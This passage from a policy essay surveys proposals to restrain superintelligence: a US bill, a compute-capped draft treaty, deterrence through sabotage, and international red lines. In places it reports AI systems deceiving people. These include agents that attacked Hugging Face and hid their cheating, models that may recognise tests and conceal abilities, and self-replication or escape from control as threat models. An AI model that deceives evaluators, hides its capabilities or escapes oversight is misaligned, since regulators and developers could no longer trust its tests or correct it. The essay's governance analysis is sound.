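| What it restrains | Developing superintelligence | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Developing systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
| Who enforces it | Not specified | Department of Artificial Intelligence | US government, until the department is running |
| What lifts it | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | A new act of Congress | A fully staffed department with clear rules |

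The ban, as written, is stricter than the superintelligence statement. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to reverse it. Until Congress did so, building superintelligence would remain a crime, even if every scientist agreed that developers could do it safely and the public wanted it. Bengio could therefore stand by the statement and oppose the bill without contradicting himself.

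In another respect the ban is weaker, because no Congress can bind the next one. A later majority, with the president's agreement, could repeal it out of fear of China or under pressure from investors, without consulting any scientists. The pause could also end without any finding that AI had become safe. A president who wanted to end it could staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules, while one who wanted to prolong it could leave posts empty.

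### Support and opposition

Casar and Sanders published statements of support from people in the industry. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

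Hinton, Bengio and Russell do not seem to have taken a public position on the bill. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders said that he was no expert but listened to experts, and he quoted Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent and Bengio's remark that "we're playing with fire" (Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). Both quotations concern the danger, and Sanders used the scientists' authority on it to support his own remedy.

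Opponents of the bill include Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank. He called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. The pause would still delay any benefits that depend on the strongest general models.

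Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' worry about superintelligence but did not endorse the ban, asking instead for "a more measured approach". The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are still in committee. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which makes a hearing more likely. But the bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto whatever passes.

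### No test in advance

A court can enforce a ban on superintelligence only if it can tell what a superintelligence is. Supporters of a ban have described superintelligence in several ways, in the preamble to the superintelligence statement (reproduced by Mowshowitz), the sponsors' release of 23 September (reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), and Sanders's post on X (quoted in NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail*, 2026).

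| Text | Level the AI must reach | Range of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the superintelligence statement | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| The institute's announcement | Better than all humans | Most cognitive tasks |
| The bill's summary, 3 September | Equal to or better than human performance | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| The sponsors' release, 23 September | Better than human performance | Most domains |
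| Sanders on X, 3 September | Smarter than any human | Not specified |

Suppose a model beats a typical adult on 85 out of 100 representative mental tasks, and beats the best specialist on 40. Under the definition of 23 September, it is a superintelligence if "human" means a typical adult, but not if it means the best specialist. It falls far short of the standard in the statement's preamble. A developer who risks 20 years in prison would need to know which comparison a court will make.

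Small changes in wording also matter. A Senate bill of July 2025 defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually considered a lower level than superintelligence, as AI that could "match or exceed" human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50. Sanders and Casar used nearly the same words for superintelligence on 3 September. OpenAI released its model Astra that day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the Senate bill's definition might have covered a product already on the market.

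The release of 23 September drops the word "match", which avoids that result. It also omits an earlier phrase about systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the prohibited level, and that omission could matter more. One of Mowshowitz's readers had argued that an AI equal to a human becomes superhuman as soon as its owner adds hardware to speed up its thinking or runs many copies. If so, a developer could lawfully build a system that needs only more chips to reach the prohibited level.

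Better drafting could settle many of these questions but would not solve the problem of timing. Developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it after training, while a ban on development has to apply before training. The other half of the bill's definition, a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is harder still to check, because nobody can let a system try. A model that recognises a test may also conceal what it can do.

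Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. The comparison justifies demanding a ban before the details are ready, but it is less useful for writing the law. Legislators can set a minimum working age of 14 or 15 and correct it later, with moderate harm in the meantime. If the scientists' diagnosis is right, a definition of superintelligence that is wrong by one generation of models could permit the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

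Mowshowitz prefers to prohibit any action that has a substantial chance of leading to superintelligence. Such a rule would not require certainty, but someone would still have to estimate the chance, and experts' estimates of AI risk already differ enormously. He also said that the loudest critics of the statement did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, the rule would restrict them little in the meantime. This was a good answer in October 2025, but it is weaker now that companies claim to be close to automating their own research, because their work may already have a substantial chance of leading to superintelligence.

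In practice, the bill relies on watching for what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, so it would intervene during the process that might lead to superintelligence.

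Evaluators can test for at least some of these characteristics in existing systems, but the list may cover far too many systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, so a strict ban on systems that can deceive people might cover today's models. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. Companies would need to know whether these characteristics make a system illegal or only serve as warning signs.

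Computing power is easier to measure in advance, but it is also an imperfect guide to ability. Lawmakers disagree about where to set the limit. S. 2938, another Senate bill, puts the threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold Sanders and Casar set (Congress Docket).

The objection therefore holds against a ban that relies on recognising superintelligence itself. Adding a safety margin can avoid this problem, though the ban would then prohibit some harmless systems. How wide the margin should be depends on how soon one expects dangerous systems.

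### Who declares a consensus

"Scientific consensus" is as hard to define as superintelligence. The statement does not specify whose opinion counts, how many must agree, or how low they must agree the risk is.

Whether the prohibition could be lifted depends heavily on how consensus is defined. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, 52 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent. If consensus meant only that most researchers considered the risk to be below 10 percent, the condition could have been met before ChatGPT became famous. Requiring unanimity would let Yudkowsky alone keep the prohibition in place. The survey asked about AI's effects in general, not about a particular plan for building superintelligence, but a poll on such a plan would also need a threshold.

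Choosing the judges is no easier. Most of the researchers who know the strongest systems best work for companies that would profit from building superintelligence, and many of the independent scientists have already signed the statement. Each group could look biased to the other, even if all its members judged honestly.

Public buy-in is easier to count because governments can hold a vote, but the question has to be about superintelligence. Sanders told the Senate that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit new data centres. Landes gives a lower figure, about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45, and explains that voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Voters could therefore have rejected data centres without having any view on superintelligence.

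In the exchange that Mowshowitz records, the blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness, arguing that people can first establish that they care about a problem and then work out specific plans. That is a fair defence of an open letter, but a government that wanted to turn the letter into law would have to appoint a body, tell it what evidence to examine and set its voting rules. Drug regulators work this way and do not wait for every pharmacologist to agree.

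Sanders and Casar propose an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts, but it would only advise the department and could not lift a permanent ban. A future law could let such a board decide whether to lift the ban. The prohibition would then closely resemble Russell's version, in which a developer may proceed once it has shown adequate safety. Signatories who wanted a ban for the foreseeable future might be dismayed if a majority of a small committee ended it, and the outcome would depend heavily on who appointed the members.

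An American board's decisions would also apply only to developers under American law. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the United States to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. In November 2025, ten months before the bill, researchers published a draft treaty that would carry out such a ban by limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure more easily than intelligence.

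## Treaty limits on computing power

The draft comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do. Since that becomes clear only after training, they propose limiting the computation used in training instead. They measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule or ban applies.

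Governments have already used such thresholds, though only to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order of 2023, which Donald Trump has since rescinded, used 10^26.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Anyone who has a trained model can copy the file at almost no cost and send it across any border, but training a frontier model requires thousands of physical chips. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

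Very few companies can make these chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. A single company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own supply chain is still developing.

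Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. Several hundred thousand of these chips need as much electricity as a small city, and the transmission lines are visible in satellite images.

Aguirre thinks much of the enforcement could be built into the chips themselves, as remote locking is built into phones. A regulator could license a chip for a certain amount of computation, after which it would stop until it received new permission. The regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most about 150 kilometres away.

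He believes that today's chips already have the features needed for a first version. The institute's researchers are less confident, because they expect the owners of current chips to find ways around remote monitoring. They estimate that controls strong enough to resist a capable state would take another two to five years to develop, so their treaty starts with on-site inspectors.

In a November 2026 interview with CBS News, Bengio complained that most computing power goes into training future models rather than using existing ones to benefit society. A limit on training that left existing models running would address this complaint, but he seems to hope for something quicker than a treaty. He said that during the pandemic, people acted and coordinated without waiting for "an international agreement that would take a decade".

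### What the draft treaty would prohibit

The institute's draft has fifteen articles. Its central rules sort training runs by size:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- A developer who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit the code and the data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
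- Models from before the treaty may stay in use, but nobody may spend more than 10^23 FLOP on training them further.

The treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A second limit would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

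The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. In realistic use, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could train a model that should have been monitored, but training a prohibited one would take impractically long. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in less than three hours.

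The researchers chose a ceiling below the level of 2025's leading models to leave a margin for better algorithms. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had.

The treaty would also restrict research, since better methods can make a model more capable without more computation. These limits would apply to work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think the treaty would fail without doing so.

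They see a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private person had produced it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. Enforcement would also depend on states interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Such monitoring may be feasible for the current frontier, since the leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but millions of people know the basics of the field.

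### Inspection and force

The United States and China would lead the agreement and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, another developer might need a couple of years to do so.

Governments would search for the chips by combining sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and espionage. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

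Medium-sized clusters are the hardest to police. The researchers think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in twelve days. In a year it could perform about 3×10^25 operations, more than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. Sales records alone would miss many chips, because smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to the researchers.

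A government that suspects a hidden cluster could request a challenge inspection, and the other country would have 24 hours to grant access. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. While the United States and China are its only members, each can block inspections of its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own intelligence operations, which they would do even without a treaty.

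If a violation continues, the treaty would allow sanctions, then cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The parties would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, but a nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own soil. The examples Scher and colleagues cite, including the Stuxnet computer worm and the airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, all concern weaker states. This part of the treaty would probably deter a small country more than it would deter China or the United States.

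A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, other states could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

### The price its drafters accept

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers that an authoritarian leader could abuse, though the researchers think a company or state with its own superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom.

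These drawbacks could last for decades. The drafters leave the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open, but suggest years of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. These conditions are more specific than the consensus that the October 2025 statement requires, but they also leave open who decides whether they have been met.

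They also concede that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign, so they describe a gradual route. It would begin with a joint declaration and hotlines, move on to confidential reports on data centres and notice of large training runs, and only later reach binding limits.

### Aguirre's higher caps

Aguirre also proposes a cap on training, but sets it at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the institute's limit. He adds a second cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a system runs, which at the rate used above corresponds to about 100,000 H100s working as a single system. A model can solve harder problems if it gets more computation while it runs, and a limit on training does not restrict this.

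His caps are meant to prevent runaway superintelligence. For dangerous systems below them he relies mainly on strict liability and licensing.

He would first have the United States government ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within a year, developers would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers would have to build stronger controls into their chips. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the cap if algorithms improved, or raise it if scientists could guarantee safety.

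This plan needs less agreement at the start, because an American president could take the first step alone. Aguirre would then have the United States warn other countries that it might end its pause if they did not follow.

### The caps and real models

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2×10^25 FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10^26. Scher and colleagues give about 4×10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its low training cost. The GPT-4 estimate is about 20 times the institute's limit of 10^24.

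| Threshold | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, monitoring: 10^22 | 400 times above | 2,000 times above | 50,000 times above |
| Treaty, ban: 10^24 | 4 times above | 20 times above | 500 times above |
| Sanders and Casar's pause: 10^25 | 2.5 times below | 2 times above | 50 times above |
| S. 2938: 10^26 | 25 times below | 5 times below | 5 times above |
| Aguirre's cap: 10^27 | 250 times below | 50 times below | 2 times below |

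The institute's treaty would forbid even repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1. Aguirre's cap would have allowed xAI to train Grok 4 and then a model twice as large. The effect of limiting computation therefore depends largely on where a government sets the limit.

These comparisons are approximate because Aguirre counts more computation than most published estimates do. He includes the computation used to prepare data and, when a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, the computation used to train the larger one. Grok 4 exceeds the treaty's limit by a factor of 500, so it is over that limit under either method. But if a full count doubled Grok 4's figure, the model would reach Aguirre's limit.

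His cap has also become stricter over time. When he proposed it, it was higher than the computation used to train any existing model. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would have reached the cap of 10^27 FLOP five or six months after Grok 4, in early 2026. If they did, a government that adopted the cap now would be ordering them to train smaller models than they already have.

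### Deterrence in place of a ban

Dan Hendrycks, whose centre published the 2023 statement on extinction, doubts that states would keep to a moratorium. He set out the main alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect the major powers to restrain one another through fear of sabotage, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

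If China learned of an American project close to superintelligence, it would have a strong reason to stop it, because the United States might dominate China if the project succeeded, and everyone might suffer if its developers lost control. China could secretly sabotage the project, launch an open cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. American leaders would know this and would not start the project. The same reasoning would restrain China. The three men say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and do not advocate attacks. They contrast their approach with calls for one country to use superintelligence to gain a monopoly of power.

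Those who doubt a moratorium argue that armed forces want some of the abilities it would prohibit, such as hacking. Without a way to verify compliance, they say, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. They also argue that states would break a treaty that was not backed by the threat of force.

The institute's draft addresses the last two points better than a voluntary pause could, since most of its articles deal with verification or enforcement. It is uncertain whether the verification would work between rivals, given the vetoes and the medium-sized clusters. On the point about armed forces, Aguirre argues that superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it, so a general who understood the technology would not want it. He also notes that states have chosen not to breed cloned soldiers, although doing so is probably possible. His argument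 works only if leaders accept the scientists' diagnosis, and Trump's speech to the United Nations suggests that he does not.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides and prevent a race. But if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and risking a war.

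The two plans have more in common than their starting points suggest. Scher and colleagues consider deterrence essential to their treaty, and their list of permitted attacks closely resembles that of Hendrycks and his co-authors. Under deterrence alone, each government decides for itself which project is threatening enough to attack, and it may mistake a rival's ordinary data centre for a threat. The treaty adds an agreed limit of 10^24 FLOP, so both sides at least know in advance what will provoke a response.

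Deterrence, on the other hand, does not require a signed agreement. It also leaves companies free to improve their models as long as no rival fears a bid for superintelligence. People who expect a sudden and visible bid for dominance may think this is enough, but those who fear, as Bengio does, that ordinary progress will lead to a loss of control need a limit that applies much earlier.

### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

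The most serious technical objection to any cap is that developers learn to do more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A study that Aguirre cites found a factor of 2.5 for image recognition, and he concedes that if the most capable AI systems improved as quickly, a cap "would not be a useful one for very long".

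If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a training run at the cap after *t* years produces what would have taken *g*^*t* times as much computation at the start. The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that restrictions on research slow the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year.

| Years after the cap takes effect | Threefold improvement each year | 1.5-fold improvement each year |
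|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 729 | 11 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 58 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3,325 |

Grok 4 used about 500 times the computing power that the institute's limit would allow. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a developer who obeyed the limit could match Grok 4 in a little under six years. At 2.5 times a year it would take almost seven years, and at 1.5 times about fifteen. A fixed cap on its own would therefore delay developers by several years, which is much longer than a six-month pause but short for a treaty that may have to last for decades.

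Algorithms also improve unevenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, which equals around two years of typical progress. Another similar invention could weaken the treaty with little warning.

The estimates also cover a period when people did nearly all the research. METR's estimate that AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace suggests that the current rate may be higher. If gains in efficiency came twice as fast, the yearly factor would rise from three to nine, and the six years would shrink to less than three. A strict cap could instead slow these gains by preventing the large experiments in which researchers test many of their ideas, but nobody knows how large this effect would be.

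Both proposals would allow their numerical limits to change. Aguirre's agency could lower the cap. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval.

Lowering the cap also makes enforcement harder. To offset a threefold improvement a year, Aguirre's agency would have to reduce his limit to the institute's 10^24 FLOP within a little over six years. The clusters inspectors must find would shrink at the same rate. After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do what sixteen do now, and eventually the inspectors would have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues do not want that and doubt it is possible. This is their main argument for restricting research, and it is a strong one, because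 a cap without such restrictions gradually stops working. But the restrictions are also the hardest part of the treaty to verify and to reconcile with a free society.

The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Fifteen months later, Anthropic's models were already speeding up the company's research. A treaty signed now on the same terms would still allow AI systems that can help with the research it prohibits, and Aguirre's speed limit would not stop them either. Inspectors would have to know what existing models are working on, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult this would be, and they expect it to become harder the longer governments wait.

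## International red lines and an oversight body

A red line restricts what a model may do, or what people may do with it, whereas limits on computing power restrict how large a model developers may train. Supporters of red lines want states to agree never to permit a short list of uses and behaviours, and to leave other development free. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require a developer to get a special exception to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, even if the model only translated novels. A red line against cyberattacks would let the same developer train a model a hundred times larger, as long as it did not break into other people's computers on its own.

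Governments will probably find red lines easier to accept than a general halt, because they do not have to give up AI to agree that AI should never launch a nuclear weapon. It is harder to write each line so that an inspector can tell when a system has crossed it, and to find inspectors whom both the United States and China would trust.

### Four dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

The idea developed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the resulting statement, which has nineteen signatories.

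The signatories asked for "clear red lines" but did not name any. Under their proposal, operators would have to shut down any system that crossed one at once, along with every copy, and governments would cooperate to make sure that this is possible. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince a regulator, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross a line. The signatories also wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They asked the leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

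The scientists drew up the list itself in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed five lines, and said that they would add to them later:

1. An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself, or build a system at least as capable, unless people explicitly approve and help.
2. It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
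3. It should not give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
5. It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

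The rule on deception protects the other four, because a model that can fool its inspectors can pass their tests without being safe.

To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted countries to adopt common requirements and submit their national rules to an international audit. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to world markets. The burden of proof would lie with developers, who could meet it with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by FAR AI, a nonprofit that had helped to organise the first dialogue. The officials' enthusiasm was not a commitment, but few Western campaigners get to present their proposals to the Chinese government.

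In Venice in September 2024, the group kept the Beijing list and worked on how to apply it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduced early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. A state could require independent experts to approve the case before further training.

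The Venice signatories also proposed an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together. At first it would ensure that countries register their models and agree on tripwires and emergency plans. Later it could set standards for verification and help enforce them. Fortune (2024) reported that national authorities would come first, with an international body in the long term. At that later stage, the scientists wanted states to prevent the development of any model that could pose a global catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond a list of forbidden behaviours and comes close to banning models for their capabilities.

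The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 focused on deception and on AI systems that escape human control. Its statement discusses emerging evidence of deception in existing systems and strategies to address it, according to the dialogues' website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Sixteen months earlier, in Beijing, the scientists had treated deception as something to rule out in advance.

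### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, took the idea from the scientists' meetings to the United Nations. They launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

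The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* counted more than 200 individual signatories at the launch, and the organisers later reported more than 300. They include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Hendrycks and Tegmark, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The supporting organisations include the campaign group PauseAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which otherwise agree on little about how fast AI should advance.

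As with the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers got this range of names partly by leaving things out. Most of the former heads of state and many of the organisations would have refused to sign a text centred on extinction, so the organisers wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. They also did not endorse any particular red line. The campaign offers only examples and leaves scientists and diplomats to define the lines together.

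Some of its examples would bar people from letting AI make nuclear launch decisions and from using weapons that kill without meaningful human control. People also could not use AI to conduct mass surveillance, pose as a human, sexually exploit or manipulate children, or manipulate whole populations through superhuman persuasion. Other examples would bar developers from releasing uncontrolled agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure and from deploying systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction. Developers also could not build systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or systems that people cannot switch off immediately after losing control of them.

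States have already accepted a few of these red lines in principle. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But the nuclear agreement does not require either country to give up a model or a product, and no inspectors check whether states follow the UNESCO recommendation. These precedents show that rivals can agree on wording, but the Global Call asks for much more than that.

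The long list also creates a risk for the scientists. The diagnosis concerns a catastrophe, but most of the examples about uses address other harms, some of which are already happening. Governments could agree to protect children and forbid impersonation, announce that they had adopted red lines for AI, and do nothing about loss of control. In workshops after the launch, the organisers found that the same six areas kept coming up, including loss of control. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), written after one of these meetings, contains seven areas and adds critical infrastructure and human rights. It states that the specific red lines did not have the full consensus of participants, so experts seem to agree on the areas more easily than on the rules.

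The campaign expects a treaty to harmonise the rules, national governments to put them into law through licences, audits and penalties, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a lead organiser of the campaign, told The Verge that she wants an institution "with teeth".

### How much development the lines leave free

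Three of the five red lines in the Beijing list concern what a system is able to do, so a model that could copy itself across the internet would cross one even if it had never done so. This makes the list closer to a ban on superintelligence than it would be if it forbade only particular conduct.

This wording makes sense because if inspectors had to wait for a system to misbehave, they might catch it only after the catastrophe had begun. But a rule against an ability is still a ban on capability, even if a narrow one, and some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them. A strict line on cyberattacks could therefore prevent developers from building very good programming assistants.

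The red lines are stricter still if developers bear the burden of proof. Russell told The Verge that companies can comply by not building artificial general intelligence until they know how to make it safe. On his reading, a developer must not build a future system unless it can show that the system will stay within the lines. If nobody can show this for a superintelligence, the red lines have the same effect as the prohibition he endorsed a month later. Pachocki and Clinton signed the same call while working for companies that were training more capable models, so they probably read it more permissively.

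### The specification problem

The 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) were divided on whether red lines would work to contain the automation of AI research. Twenty of them considered that automation one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. When the interviews took place, in August and September 2025, seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

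Researchers divided most clearly by affiliation over the danger itself, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies, who regularly discuss such scenarios at work. The quotations that Field and colleagues use to illustrate the difficulties with red lines come from current and former employees of frontier companies and from the two nonprofit researchers. One company researcher thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A former company researcher pointed out that a red line could block useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. Others thought that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.

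Their most interesting objection, the specification problem, is that a red line precise enough for an inspector to measure easily, such as a score on a benchmark, no longer describes the danger. "No autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well but is too vague to measure. The forecasting researcher in the group said that the more concrete a red line becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it.

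The example below paraphrases the Beijing red line on self-improvement, which the interviewers presented to some participants, and adds two more precise versions invented for illustration.

| Version of the line | What an inspector would check | What it would miss | What it would catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must explicitly approve and help | Records of approval | A manager who approves changes that nobody understands | A spam filter that retrains itself every night |
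| People must do at least a tenth of the research | Work logs | Research that runs ten times faster | A small medical model that software builds by itself |
| The model must score below 50 percent on a test of AI research | The test result | A model that hides its ability | A model that scores 60 percent but does no research |

The tenfold figure in the second row comes from the following calculation. Suppose people need 100 days to develop a new generation of models, working one step after another. If AI takes over nine tenths of the work and does it almost instantly, only ten days of human work remain. The company has obeyed the rule, yet it can now produce 36 generations a year instead of between three and four. Raising the human share to half would limit the speed-up to a factor of two, but a company could keep disputing what counts as half of the research.

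The Venice statement contains the best available answer, although its signatories did not present it as one. It separates early-warning thresholds from the red lines themselves. A threshold can be crude, because a model that exceeds it only has to undergo closer examination. Expert evaluators then judge from the safety case whether the model would cross the red line, which can stay as broad as the danger. A score of 50 percent on a research test is a poor definition of runaway self-improvement but a reasonable point at which to begin that examination. Because this approach relies on the evaluators' judgement, the value of a red line depends heavily on who they are and what they are allowed to see.

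The participants who preferred compulsory reporting to fixed limits were asking for something that red lines also need, since an inspector cannot enforce a line without knowing what a company is doing. Reporting alone would not settle what governments do when a report is alarming.

The interviews are useful for their arguments, but they are weak evidence of what the profession thinks. The researchers did not choose their sample at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. They also told participants that a red line is a limit that "should trigger a big response", which resembles the shutdown rule from the Oxford dialogue more than an absolute prohibition. They asked about self-improvement, which may be the hardest red line to specify and is far harder to write down than a rule that a person must order every nuclear launch.

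### The scientists' letter of October 2026

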